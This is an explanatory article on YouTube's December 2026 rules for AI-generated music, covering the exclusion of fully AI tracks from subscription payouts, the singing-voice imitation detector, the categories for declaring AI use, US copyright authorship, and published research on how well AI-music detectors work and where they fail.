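# YouTube's December 2026 rules on AI-generated music: subscription payouts and the detection of imitated singing voices

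## What YouTube announced and how music earns money there

On December 4, 2026, YouTube, Google's video service, announced three changes to how it treats music made with artificial intelligence (AI). YouTube also runs YouTube Music, a song streaming service, and sells YouTube Premium, a subscription that removes most advertisements. Waleed Diab, YouTube's global head of recorded music business development, described the changes in a blog post, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026). Recordings made entirely by an AI model will no longer receive a share of what subscribers pay. A new tool will search YouTube for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices. YouTube is also recommending less low-quality AI music.

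Diab told the Financial Times that a "huge influx" of low-effort music had been taking market share and money from human artists (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). Diab declined to say how much AI music is on YouTube, and said the financial effect on artists so far was not significant.

Music generators are AI models that turn a written request, sometimes with lyrics or a sample of sound, into a finished recording. Examples include Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria. A user might ask for a slow country ballad about a lost dog, get back a complete song with vocals and instruments, and reword the request if the result disappoints. YouTube counts such a track as fully AI-generated even if a person refined it over several prompts, according to GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026). A track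 on which an artist sings and plays over a generated string section is partly AI-generated and can still earn subscription money.

The rules do not ban AI-generated music. Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, reported for Axios that Diab wants to "provide guardrails while allowing potentially new things to grow". Diab added that musicians who use Google's music generator, Lyria, or a rival product to assist their work should still be able to earn revenue and appear in recommendations. YouTube will now withhold subscription money only from tracks that such a generator makes alone.

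### What is in force and what is only beginning

YouTube wrote in the web page's one-line summary that it "now detects" simulated singing voices and "excludes" fully AI tracks from subscription payouts. In the post itself, however, Diab wrote that YouTube was "starting to roll out" the voice tool and "currently rolling out" the payout change. The post is the safer guide to how far the changes have progressed. As GeekRadar pointed out, YouTube gave no date for completing the payout change or for full access to the voice tool.

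Press accounts of the timing also differ. The A.V. Club's *YouTube is reportedly about to demonetize AI-generated music* cited a report in Variety and gave Monday, December 7 as the expected start. Diab described the payout change as already under way on the Friday before. By Sunday, Constantin had made the stronger claim that YouTube "has stopped paying" subscription royalties for such music. A musician therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether the exclusion already applies to a December royalty statement.

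YouTube's work on recommendations began before the December rules. Flynn reported that YouTube "has been reducing" the distribution of low-quality AI music on the main site and on YouTube Music, and that it was already labelling songs in which AI played a significant role. Diab's post traced this effort to the start of 2026, when YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made dealing with low-quality AI content one of the company's priorities.

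A fully AI-generated track loses its subscription money however good it is, but quality matters for recommendations, so a good track could still reach listeners that way. *YouTube Cuts AI Music Royalties, Adds Voice Clone Detector* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Diab told Billboard fully AI-generated songs are not automatically barred from YouTube Music's editorial playlists if they represent creative new formats. Diab described the change to recommendations mainly as a measure against spam.

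Under the payout change, partly AI-generated tracks keep their subscription royalties, and fully AI-generated tracks can still earn from advertisements. Several headlines made the change sound much broader by using the word "demonetize", which means to stop a track from earning. They include Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026), Hutchinson's *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (2026) and Kotzer's *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (2026). Stereogum's article did mention that fully AI-generated tracks can still earn from advertisements. The A.V. Club reported that YouTube would demonetize every AI song on the service, but added that the position on advertising was unclear.

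### How a track reaches YouTube and what it earns

Music gets onto YouTube in two main ways. Anyone with a channel can upload a video that contains a song, and record labels and distributors supply recordings to the YouTube Music catalogue. Distributors deliver recordings from artists and labels to streaming services and pass the royalties back.

An independent musician typically gives the distributor an audio file, a cover picture and metadata such as the title, performers and rights owner. The distributor then sends these to YouTube. YouTube's *Content ID for music partners* lists two ways to send them: a spreadsheet, or an automatic feed in DDEX, a standard music industry format for exchanging such data. YouTube publishes the result as an Art Track, a video that shows the cover picture while the recording plays.

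Partners can also declare AI use when they deliver a track, through the metadata, a spreadsheet-style template or YouTube Studio, the site's management page for uploaders. If they leave the field blank, YouTube can classify the track itself, according to GeekRadar. A musician who works through a distributor relies on that company to pass on the declaration correctly, and the declaration now affects payouts.

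A track on YouTube can earn ad revenue and subscription revenue. Ad revenue comes from the advertisements YouTube shows with a video or track. Subscription revenue comes from the fees customers pay for YouTube Music and YouTube Premium. YouTube shares part of these fees, called the subscription pool, among music rights holders. A monthly fee isn't tied to any particular song, so YouTube has to divide the pool by some measure of listening, and each extra track that counts in the division leaves less for the others.

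Once the exclusion applies, a play of a fully AI-generated song by a Premium subscriber who sees no advertisement will earn the song's owner nothing. If someone on the free service plays the same song, an advertisement may run and the owner may receive a share of what the advertiser pays.

YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in royalties in the year to June 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Constantin relayed. That total is for royalties in general and does not separate out the subscription pool, which is the part that is changing.

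Houghton noted that to earn advertising income, fully AI-generated tracks must meet the rules of the YouTube Partner Program, through which channels share in advertising money. Those rules exclude mass-produced, generic, repetitive or manipulative content. Someone who uploads hundreds of near-identical generated songs could therefore lose both subscription and advertising income, while someone who makes a single distinctive one might keep the advertising income. How much fully AI-generated music continues to earn will depend a good deal on how strictly YouTube applies these rules, which predate the announcement.

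### Content ID, the model for the voice tool

Diab presented the voice tool as an extension of the thinking behind Content ID, the system YouTube built nearly 20 years ago to find copyrighted music in other people's uploads. A typical case is a home video with a hit song playing in the background.

A rights holder first registers a work with Content ID by uploading a reference copy and metadata. This creates an entry for one piece of intellectual property, which YouTube calls an asset. A song usually involves at least two kinds of asset, because the recording and the composition are separate works and often have different owners. A label registers the recording, and a music publisher registers its share of the composition. To put the song on YouTube Music, the label or distributor also has to deliver an Art Track.

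YouTube then scans uploaded videos against the registered references. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the owner's behalf and applies the policy that the owner has chosen:

- monetize, which lets the owner earn from the video;
- block, which stops people from watching it;
- track, which leaves the video up and gives the owner viewing figures.

If the owner of the recording chooses to monetize a video and the owner of the composition chooses to block it, YouTube applies the more restrictive policy and blocks the video.

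Content ID can only identify the use of registered works. A newly generated song that imitates a famous voice may not reuse any existing recording or tune, so Content ID would have nothing to match. The new tool is meant to detect such songs by looking for the voice.

But voice detection gives artists fewer options than Content ID. An artist who takes part, or the artist's representative, can ask YouTube to remove a match or leave it up. Flynn reported that artists cannot yet collect money from the matches, as they could under Content ID. Diab said that control and choice had to come first and "may lead to future opportunities".

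### Earlier steps

YouTube had been moving towards these measures for more than three years.

- August 2023: YouTube began working with record labels on rules for AI-generated music and promised further investment in Content ID, as The Verge reported in *YouTube is figuring out its AI strategy by working with music labels*.
- November 2023: YouTube said that it would let music partners request the removal of AI-generated music that mimics an artist's singing or rapping voice, according to Loeb & Loeb's *YouTube to crack down on deepfake music* (2023).
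- September 2024: YouTube announced that it was developing separate tools to find simulated singing voices and AI-generated faces, according to Weatherbed, in *YouTube is making new tools to protect creators from AI copycats*.
- September 2025: After a pilot with the talent agency Creative Artists Agency, YouTube said that it would offer the face tool to everyone in its Partner Program, according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025).
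- October 2025: YouTube launched the face tool, which requires a photo ID and a selfie video before it shows a creator any matches, as MacRumors (2025) described.
- April 2026: YouTube opened the face tool to celebrities and their agencies, whether or not the celebrity has a channel, as it announced in *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026).
- October 14, 2026: YouTube Music began labelling songs "created primarily using generative AI", according to Li (2026), in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*.

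The singing-voice tool arrived more than two years after YouTube first described it and more than a year after the equivalent tool for faces.

The October labels show that AI was used in a song, but not whether the song's owner receives a share of the listener's subscription under the December payout rule. *Hate AI songs?* (McNeal, 2026) reports that a listener who taps the label sees a message that the audio "was altered or fully generated using AI". The same message therefore covers fully generated tracks and tracks that people altered with AI, although only the fully generated ones lose subscription money.

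### What changes for each kind of track

How the payout rule treats a track does not depend on whether it resembles a singer's voice. GeekRadar noted that a generated instrumental can lose its subscription money without imitating anyone, while a partly generated song can stay in the pool even if it contains a vocal imitation that the singer wants taken down. The last column of the table below can therefore overlap with either of the others.

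| | Fully AI-generated track | Partly AI-generated track | Track that imitates a known singer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription pool | No share, once the change applies | Still eligible | Depends on whether the track is fully or partly AI-generated |
| Ad revenue | Possible, if the track meets YouTube's other rules | Possible, under the same rules | Possible while the track stays up, under the same rules; the singer cannot yet claim the money through the voice tool |
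| Recommendations | Fewer if YouTube considers the track low-quality | Fewer if YouTube considers the track low-quality | Fewer if YouTube considers the track low-quality |
| Label for listeners | Yes, once YouTube has identified the track | Only if AI played a large enough part | Depends on how large a part AI played |
| Removal | Not merely for being AI-generated | Not merely for using AI | A participating singer or representative can request it, or leave the track up |

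## Deciding whether a track is fully AI-generated

The payout rule depends on the phrase "fully AI", which Diab's post did not define, as Pritchard (2026) pointed out in *YouTube Cuts Fully AI-Generated Music From Subscription Payouts*. YouTube has given its music partners instructions with examples, which GeekRadar described the day after the announcement. Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, therefore overstated slightly in writing that nobody had spelled out where "fully" ends and "assisted" begins. The examples cover most of the common ways to use AI in a song, but they are less helpful when a person writes the words and a generator does everything else.

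### The three categories

YouTube Music introduced its categories in October 2026, two months before any money depended on them. Houghton gives their names:

- Fully Gen AI: a generator produced the entire finished track.
- Partly Gen AI: the track combines generated material with human-made parts, such as an artist's own singing.
- No Gen AI: people made the track, perhaps with ordinary studio software, and it contains no generated material.

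As GeekRadar explained, the distinction depends on what the tool supplied. A producer who asks a generator for a bass part is adding generated material to the track, while one who slightly reduces the bass in a live take is only adjusting an existing performance, even if the software uses AI.

GeekRadar and Houghton both assume that the payout rule uses these categories. Diab did not say so, but the assumption is reasonable because "fully AI" is close to the name of the first category. YouTube designed the categories for disclosure, where a vague boundary did little harm because the only consequence was a label. The boundary matters more now that a share of the subscription pool depends on it.

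### How a partner declares AI use

Partners declare AI use through metadata, a spreadsheet-style template or YouTube Studio, depending on how they deliver their catalogue. Those using the DDEX feed send YouTube each release as a structured message, with separate parts that describe the recordings and artwork, group them into singles and albums, and set commercial terms such as the countries where YouTube may offer the release. YouTube's overview of the feed lists no AI field among these parts, but GeekRadar reports that delivery metadata can include the declaration.

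Most independent musicians see only a form on their distributor's website, not that message. The distributor LabelGrid asks about AI in three fields. One covers the composition, so a musician can declare an AI-generated melody separately from AI-generated sound. Each field has four options: no AI, minor assistance, material portions generated by AI, and entirely AI-generated.

These answers only partly match YouTube's three categories. "Entirely AI-generated" audio corresponds to Fully Gen AI, and "material portions" to Partly Gen AI. "Minor assistance" could mean automated mastering, which YouTube counts as No Gen AI, or a few seconds of generated strings, which would make the track Partly Gen AI. The musician keeps the subscription money in either case, but confusing "material portions" with "entirely" can cost the musician that money.

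If a partner leaves the field blank, YouTube can classify the track itself. It can also add its own signals to a partner's declaration. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reported that YouTube identifies fully AI-generated tracks with its own technology, disclosures and digital watermarks, which are hidden marks that some generators put in their output. Boles warned that metadata, flags from labels and detector scores will not always agree. YouTube has not explained which prevails when a distributor declares a track partly AI-generated but YouTube's own signals indicate that it is fully AI-generated.

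People who upload videos to their own channels follow different instructions. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires them to declare AI-generated music when it is the main focus of a video. They answer yes or no to a single question, "AI use". A yes can mean that AI made or altered the content "fully or partially", so YouTube needs other evidence to determine whether a song falls under the payout rule.

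YouTube promises in the same instructions that disclosure will not limit a video's audience "or impact its eligibility to earn money". That promise now needs a qualification for fully AI-generated songs. Strictly speaking, such a song loses its subscription money because of how it was made, whether or not the uploader discloses it. But an uploader who expects to escape detection now has a financial reason not to disclose. YouTube can remove the content of people who consistently fail to disclose, or suspend them from its Partner Program.

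YouTube began to rely less on uploaders' honesty before the music rules arrived. In late 2023 it announced that uploaders would have to disclose realistic AI content, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*, and at first it depended on them to do so. In May 2026 YouTube started adding labels itself when an uploader had not specified whether a video used AI and its systems found significant photorealistic AI content. The option to classify a song whose AI field is blank applies the same approach to music.

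### Hard cases

**A song refined over many prompts** is still fully AI-generated. Even if someone rejects forty versions and keeps the forty-first, their effort and taste do not count as a human-made part of the song.

The classification is less clear if the same person cuts up several generated versions in an editing program and builds a new arrangement from the pieces. Every sound still comes from the generator, which suggests the first category, but the generator did not output the finished track. The example about prompts does not settle which category applies.

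Xania Monet is the best-known case of human lyrics set to generated music and vocals. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to generate the music and the singing voice. In 2025 Monet got a record deal with Hallwood Media and became the first known AI artist to enter one of Billboard's radio charts.

Published accounts of YouTube's categories lead to different answers for a Monet recording. GeekRadar describes the first category as a finished track produced entirely by a generator, which fits a Monet recording because Jones types in the lyrics and Suno produces every sound. Houghton writes that tracks combining human "vocals, instruments, or songwriting" with AI tools remain eligible. Writing lyrics is songwriting, so by this account Jones would keep the subscription money.

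GeekRadar's reading seems more likely, because YouTube's examples concern what is in the recording, and the lyrics were part of the request to the generator. It would also be odd if typing in a verse were enough to make a fully AI-generated track count as partly AI-generated. But Diab justified the rule by saying that subscription money "should benefit the people who make the music", and Jones has a fair claim to be one of those people. YouTube has not published an answer.

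YouTube's example of a partly AI-generated track is human singing over generated strings, which is easy to classify because the human contribution is so large. If Boles is right that the exclusion applies only when "AI generated all of it", a single hand-played tambourine might be enough to keep a track in the subscription pool, which would tempt some uploaders to add one.

**A generated song re-sung by a person.** Suppose a singer replaces the artificial voice in a generated song with their own and keeps the generated backing. The recording contains a human performance, so it is partly AI-generated, like the song with the string section. Unlike that song, it is mostly generated, but YouTube's examples do not set a minimum human share.

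Suppose a band replays the instruments as well, so that only the tune and words are AI-generated. The track counts as No Gen AI if YouTube looks only at the recording, but as partly AI-generated if it also looks at the songwriting. The band gets paid either way. Boles similarly says that a songwriter who uses a model to sketch a melody remains eligible.

The classification of both the band's track and Jones's therefore depends on whether songwriting counts, which is unanswered. If it does, both tracks are partly AI-generated. If only the recording counts, the band's track contains no generative AI and Jones's is fully AI-generated.

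**Pitch correction and automated mastering.** Fixing a few notes in a recorded vocal with standard pitch correction does not make a track even partly AI-generated. Nor does automated mastering, in which software adjusts the loudness and tone of a finished mix. Houghton reports that Auto-Tune, the best-known pitch-correction program, also belongs under No Gen AI. YouTube has a similar rule for video creators, who need not declare audio repair or effects that enhance "previously recorded audio". A tool that repairs a damaged vocal by generating the missing words is harder to classify. It adds a small piece of new performance, so by GeekRadar's test the track should count as partly AI-generated, even if the singer considers it a repair.

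YouTube treats a human recording with a generated video as a partly AI-generated submission, according to GeekRadar. The category can therefore describe the whole submission, not just the song. A viewer might see an AI disclosure while listening to a fully human recording. The same recording, delivered to YouTube Music with a cover photograph instead of the video, would contain no generated material.

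If generated pictures can make a human song "partly" generated, then a filmed video might make a song produced entirely by Suno count as only "partly" generated too. That would defeat the purpose of a rule about tracks. YouTube presumably judges the audio alone when it divides the subscription money, but the music video example does not confirm this.

### A track can carry the label and still be paid

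The October listener label has a lower threshold than the payout rule, because it applies to any song that is "primarily" the work of generative AI. McNeal gives the example of an artist who uses a model to create a song's composition and vocals, and says that a song with minimal AI use could go unlabelled.

If that artist also plays the guitar and drums, the song meets McNeal's description and should get a label. But because it contains human playing, it is only partly AI-generated and can earn subscription money. A fully AI-generated track is also primarily AI-generated, so it should always carry the label once YouTube has identified it.

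YouTube made the threshold less clear in December by describing the labelled songs as those in which AI played a "significant role", which sounds like a lower bar than "primarily". A generated string section that carries the chorus might be significant without being the main part of the song. Apple similarly asks for a tag on tracks "primarily derived from a generative AI service", wording that Complete Music Update (2026) called "very much open to interpretation".

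The Australian record industry body, ARIA, has a more concrete definition. It counts a recording as primarily AI-generated if AI generated the lead vocal or a key instrumental performance, or if the music came entirely from prompts. To count as AI-assisted, a track needs humans on the lead vocal and primary instruments. This definition settles many questions that the word "primarily" leaves open, but it can be severe. If a songwriter played every instrument but used an AI-generated lead vocal, ARIA would count the recording as primarily AI-generated, while YouTube would still give it subscription payouts.

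"Fully" is easier to apply than "primarily" because one human-made part takes a track out of the category, so nobody has to weigh a human guitar against a generated voice. The "fully" standard also spares many working musicians. Boles cites a survey by the distributor Ditto Music in which 47% of more than 5,000 independent artists said they used AI somewhere in their process. The figure covers everything from brainstorming to generated vocals, so it cannot show how many artists a stricter rule would have affected, but it does show why a rule against any use of AI would have been hard to defend.

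### Human authorship in copyright law

US copyright law also distinguishes human work from machine output, but it does so for each part of a work, based on who created the expression in that part. The second part of the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, concludes that prompts alone, with the technology then generally available, do not give a user enough control over the output to make the user its author. Repeatedly revising a prompt does not make the user the author either, because the user is in effect generating more chance results and choosing among them. YouTube reaches much the same conclusion about the song refined over many prompts.

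In other cases, the two approaches differ. The Copyright Office accepts that people can own any of their own work that remains perceptible in generated output, as well as their creative selection or arrangement of generated material. Copyright can therefore protect one part of a song and leave another part free for anyone to use, whereas YouTube makes one yes-or-no decision about the whole track.

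The courts have settled only the case in which no human is named as an author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, listing a machine as its sole author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled in March 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had listed no human author, the appeals court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute.

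The table applies the three tests to the cases above. The label entries are inferences from the word "primarily", and the copyright entries assume that the human-made parts are original enough to qualify.

| Track | Subscription money | Listener label | What a person can own under US copyright law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated song refined over many prompts | No | Yes | Nothing that came from prompts alone |
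| Human lyrics, generated music and voice | Unresolved; probably no | Yes | The lyrics |
| Human singing and playing over generated strings | Yes | Probably not | Everything except the generated strings |
| Generated song re-sung over its generated backing | Yes | Probably | The new vocal performance |
| Generated song replayed and re-sung by a band | Yes | Unclear | The band's recording, but not the tune or words |
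| Human recording with pitch correction and automated mastering | Yes | No | The whole recording |
| Human recording with a generated video | Yes | Possibly, on the video | The recording, but not the generated pictures |

Jones could therefore own the lyrics of a Monet song and still receive nothing from the subscription pool for the recording. The band, by contrast, can collect subscription money for its recording of a generated song, but it cannot use US copyright law to stop another band from recording the same tune.

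## Detecting AI tracks that were not declared

The payout rule gives some uploaders a reason to hide their use of AI, so YouTube needs a way to find undeclared AI tracks. It cannot rely on listening alone, because 97% of the 9,000 participants in a blind test by the streaming service Deezer could not tell fully AI-generated tracks from human-made ones (cited in Du, Li and He, 2026, *IncrementDET*).

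Constantin reported that, besides disclosures, YouTube uses watermarks and its own technology to identify AI music. Diab's post does not explain how the watermarks or the technology work, and GeekRadar noted that the post gives no error rate. Published research on other detectors is therefore the best available guide to how well such a system can work.

### Provenance metadata and watermarks

Some music generators mark their output, for example by attaching provenance metadata, a record of where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A generator that follows the standard writes a statement that a generative model made the file, ties the statement to the file with a digital fingerprint, and signs it cryptographically. A streaming service can then check whether anyone has changed the statement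 or the audio since.

Uploaders can normally correct an AI label that YouTube's systems have added to a video by mistake. But YouTube said in May 2026 that the label is permanent if C2PA metadata shows that AI fully generated the content, or if the uploader used YouTube's own AI tools. It has not said whether the same applies to songs that distributors deliver.

The metadata is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the sound, not in it. A musician who opens a generated song in an editing program and exports a new file may remove the metadata by accident, so its absence can't be used to tell how a track was made.

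A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the audio itself and can survive a change of file format. Google DeepMind's SynthID, which Google uses to mark music from Lyria, adds an inaudible pattern to the sound that matching software can recognize. Google owns both Lyria and YouTube, so it is well placed to check uploads for this mark. But a song from a generator that doesn't use SynthID will not contain it, and YouTube has not said which other watermarks it can read.

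In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) suggested that watermarks could stop most casual users from passing off generated music, but called the technique "far from flawless". A watermark also cannot settle whether the payout rule applies. For example, a Lyria watermark shows that Lyria made some of the sound, but an artist may have sung over it.

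### Why generated audio leaves traces

If no metadata or watermark identifies a track as AI-generated, YouTube has to judge from the audio. The usual tool is a classifier, a model trained on many labelled examples to sort tracks into human-made and AI-generated.

Afchar and the other two researchers work at Deezer, and their classifier looks for traces of the decoder, one of the two main parts of many music generators. The first part produces a compressed sequence that represents the music, and the decoder expands that sequence into a sound wave with tens of thousands of values per second. The researchers reasoned that a decoder's output would be easier to recognize than a generator's musical style.

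The Deezer team later explained the traces in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). Fourier analysis breaks a sound down into the frequencies it contains. In generated music, the team found small peaks at regular intervals, which come from the way many decoders expand the signal:

1. A decoder layer inserts zeros between the values it receives. If the layer expands the signal four times, the sequence 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.
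2. The original sequence was constant, so it contained no tone. The new one is a pulse that repeats every four steps, and a regular pulse contains a tone at its own rate and at multiples of that rate. The signals inside a real decoder vary, but they usually have a strong constant component, which produces the same effect.
3. The layer smooths the result with a learned filter. The filter is only a few values long, so it can raise or lower broad ranges of frequencies but is unlikely to cancel every narrow peak.

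If the layer receives *f* values per second and expands them *k* times, the peaks lie at 0, *f*, 2*f* and so on, up to half the new rate. An eightfold expansion creates five peaks. Later layers copy the peaks from earlier ones and add their own. Encodec, an audio compression model from Meta, has four such layers, which expand the signal 8, 5, 4 and 2 times, or 320 times in all. To produce 48,000 values per second, it must start from 150, so it creates 161 peaks spaced 150 hertz apart.

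The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it was trained on. The team trained a decoder called DAC four times, using three music collections, and the peaks appeared in the same places each time. A company therefore cannot remove them just by training on better music. However, changing the decoder's design can move the peaks, and a detector that checks only the old positions may miss them.

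### High scores on familiar generators

For their first experiment, Afchar and colleagues took 25,000 tracks from the Free Music Archive, an online collection of openly licensed music. They made nine artificial copies of each track by passing it through four decoders in a total of nine settings. The copies had the same music and file quality as the originals, so the classifier could not rely on differences in genre, for example. It classified 99.8% of the test examples correctly. It also recognized 99.9% of 2,500 excerpts from MusicGen, a generator absent from the training data. But MusicGen uses Encodec, one of the four decoders, so the classifier had already been trained on the traces it leaves.

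*SONICS* (Rahman, Paul and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection closer to what a distributor might deliver. Of its 97,164 songs, 49,074 came from Suno and Udio and 48,090 are human recordings found on YouTube. Some of the generated songs use lyrics from real songs, but Suno or Udio produced all the sound. The paper also introduces a detector, SpecTTTra, that can examine a long stretch of a song for patterns such as repeated verses.

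The Deezer team tried a much simpler detector on the same generated songs. It averages the frequencies over a whole track, which blurs the melody, then subtracts the smooth background so that only the peaks remain. A statistical model with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 20 million in SpecTTTra, classifies the result. The table gives the percentage of tracks each detector classified correctly. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different human recordings.

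| Tracks | Deezer's peak detector | SpecTTTra |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 99.97 | 99 |
| Suno v3.5, in training data | 100 | 100 |
| Udio 130, in training data | 100 | 100 |
| Suno v3, not in training data | 100 | 96 |
| Suno v2, not in training data | 99.9 | 78 |
| Udio 32, not in training data | 39.8 | 96 |

Both detectors were perfect on the versions they were trained on, but each had trouble with a different unseen version. The Deezer team suspected that Udio had changed its decoder between versions, which would explain why the peak detector missed most of the Udio 32 songs.

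### New generators

In 2026 Du and colleagues tested how well detectors find tracks from generators they were not trained on. They used twelve generators, left a different one out of the training each time, and set the detectors to flag no more than about 5% of human tracks. On average, SpecTTTra found 40% of the tracks from the missing generator, and the researchers' own detector, IncrementDET, found 68%. When the missing generator was Suno, SpecTTTra found 35% and IncrementDET 26%. An error rate of 5% on human tracks would be far too high for a rule that withholds pay. At a stricter setting of 1%, SpecTTTra found only 11% of the Suno tracks and IncrementDET 10%.

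A detector can improve quickly once it has examples of a new generator's tracks. IncrementDET adds a small classifier for each new generator without changing the existing ones. With 25 tracks from the new generator, its average detection rate rose to 93%, although it reached only 57% for Suno. YouTube could presumably make or collect many more examples, so its system should be weakest just after a new generator appears.

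But each added classifier raises the chance of flagging a human track by mistake. If each of twelve classifiers wrongly flagged 5% of human tracks, and their errors were independent, together they would flag 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). In the experiment the errors overlapped somewhat, and the total was 34% for human music from familiar sources and 41% for music from new ones. Du and colleagues solved most of the problem by making each classifier stricter as more were added. With twelve classifiers, each may flag only about 0.43% of human tracks. This kept the total between 3.2% and 4.3% on familiar sources, but it still reached 7.9% on new ones.

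All the tracks in this study were instrumental, and the detectors analyzed only five seconds of each. Most songs on YouTube Music have vocals and last for minutes, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

### Altered audio

People rarely publish a generator's output untouched. They adjust the sound, save it in another format or put it under a video, and some deliberately try to disguise it. Afchar and colleagues tested several ordinary alterations on their classifier, which had reached 99.8% accuracy. Some had little effect, but after others the classifier detected fewer than 2% of the tracks from decoders whose output it had previously recognized almost every time.

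The classifier's accuracy on human recordings stayed above 99% throughout. The researchers concluded that it detects traces learned in training and labels everything else as human. This is good for honest musicians, because a damaged trace leads to a missed AI track, not a false accusation. Training on altered examples restored the classifier's accuracy on altered AI tracks, but the researchers warned that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method", and compared keeping the classifier current to updating antivirus software.

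Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, redesigned the detector to handle one alteration, a change of speed. Speeding up a recording multiplies all its frequencies by the same number. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the whole pattern of peaks by a fixed distance without changing its shape. The new detector slides its own copy of the pattern along the scale until it finds the best fit.

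Researchers tested the new detector on altered tracks from Suno v5. It had an F1 score of 0.986, compared with 0.675 for the earlier peak detector, even though both had trained on altered tracks. The F1 score combines missed tracks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The new detector has no built-in protection against other kinds of alteration, and the researchers trained it on only three versions of Suno and Udio.

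Compression is a more routine test, because it happens whenever someone saves a song as an MP3. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven detectors on 361,166 tracks. After MP3 compression, four detectors missed fewer than 1% of AI-generated tracks. AST, which had been nearly perfect on uncompressed tracks, missed 25%. Ircam Amplify, a commercial detector, went from missing 29% to missing 64%. Detectors can therefore handle compression well, but a detector's score on uncompressed tracks does not show whether it will.

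### Unfamiliar human music

The same study's most worrying result for musicians is that the detectors flagged human recordings as AI-generated. Liu and colleagues tested them on 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before today's music generators existed, so every flag was a mistake. Deezer's peak detector, which the researchers had trained on their own collection, flagged 5.6% of the tracks, and AST flagged 20%. Four other detectors that had scored about 99.5% or better on familiar music flagged more than 40%.

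Deezer's method probably did best because it looks for specific peaks that human recordings lack. Another explanation Liu and colleagues offered is that it may simply tend to classify tracks as human, since it also missed many tracks from generators it had not trained on.

An experiment by Du and colleagues shows how a detector can misclassify human music. Five of their generators produced only ten-second clips, while the human tracks were longer, and the detector SpecTTTra learned to use this difference when it was trained on long inputs. It flagged only 0.5% of the human tracks as AI-generated at full length, but flagged all of them once the researchers had cut each track to ten seconds and filled the rest with silence. The researchers removed this clue from their main tests, but other clues are harder to notice. One of their classifiers could tell one collection of human music from the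 rest almost perfectly because that collection's files had been saved as low-quality MP3s.

Musicians with old or unusually processed recordings may have their work wrongly flagged as AI-generated more often than the average error rate. To measure this risk, YouTube would need to test its system on many kinds of human music, including home recordings and digitized tapes.

### Tracks that combine human and AI parts

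Most detectors only separate human music from AI music, but YouTube also has to recognize tracks that combine the two.

For *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026), Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues started with 240 songs for which they had each part, such as the vocals or bass, as a separate recording. They passed the parts through Encodec to add the traces that a decoder leaves, then combined original and processed parts in every possible way, making 21,212 mixes. For each mix they calculated the share of the total sound energy that came from the processed parts, so loud drums counted for more than a quiet guitar.

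They then ran a detector like the one Afchar and colleagues had built, which scores each track from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The typical score stayed near 0.05 while the AI share was below half, and rose to about 0.97 when the share exceeded 90%. Drums and guitar were much easier to detect than vocals or bass, whose processed and original versions often received similar scores.

This pattern suits YouTube's rule in one respect, because a mostly human recording with an added AI-generated string section is unlikely to score high. But a song with a quiet human part and a loud generated backing could score almost the same as a fully AI-generated one. The detector cannot reliably detect a human part as small as a single tambourine.

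Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues also trained a model to estimate the AI share directly. Its estimates were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, which is close enough to show roughly how much AI a track contains but too coarse to separate 95% from 100%. The processed parts were human performances with a decoder's traces added, so the model's accuracy on parts that a generator composed has yet to be shown.

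For MUSEBENCH's "human-AI co-creation" category, Liu and colleagues had a generator produce new versions of human recordings. All the final audio came from the generator, so YouTube might well consider these tracks fully AI-generated despite the category's name. The detectors missed between 0% and 40% of them.

For borderline songs, YouTube will probably need evidence from outside the finished audio, such as the artist's separate vocal recording.

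### How many flags would be wrong

The number of human musicians affected also depends on what share of the tracks YouTube scans are AI-generated. Suppose a detector finds 98% of fully AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. These rates are assumptions, since YouTube has published none. The table shows the results for a million tracks if 40% were AI-generated and if 1% were.

| | 40% AI-generated | 1% AI-generated |
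|---|---|---|
| AI tracks flagged | 392,000 | 9,800 |
| AI tracks missed | 8,000 | 200 |
| Human tracks wrongly flagged | 3,000 | 4,950 |
| Human tracks as a share of all flags | 0.8% | 34% |

The detector works equally well in both cases, but the second has so few AI tracks that a third of the detector's flags are wrong.

The first column resembles new uploads. Deezer said in April 2026 that 44% of the music it received each day was AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide. That figure comes from Deezer's own detector, which it also sells. An Apple executive similarly said that more than a third of monthly uploads to Apple Music were entirely AI-generated, according to MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026). The second column is closer to a catalogue that includes decades of older recordings. YouTube could avoid many mistakes by not scanning music it received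 before AI music generators existed.

The same Apple executive said that AI music accounted for less than 0.5% of listening. Royalties depend on listening, so this figure matters more for payouts than the share of uploads. If YouTube's share were also 0.5%, and the assumed detector made mistakes equally often on popular and obscure songs, about half of the plays that lost subscription money would be of human music. That would be only about one in every 200 human plays, but the losses would fall on the particular artists whose songs were misidentified.

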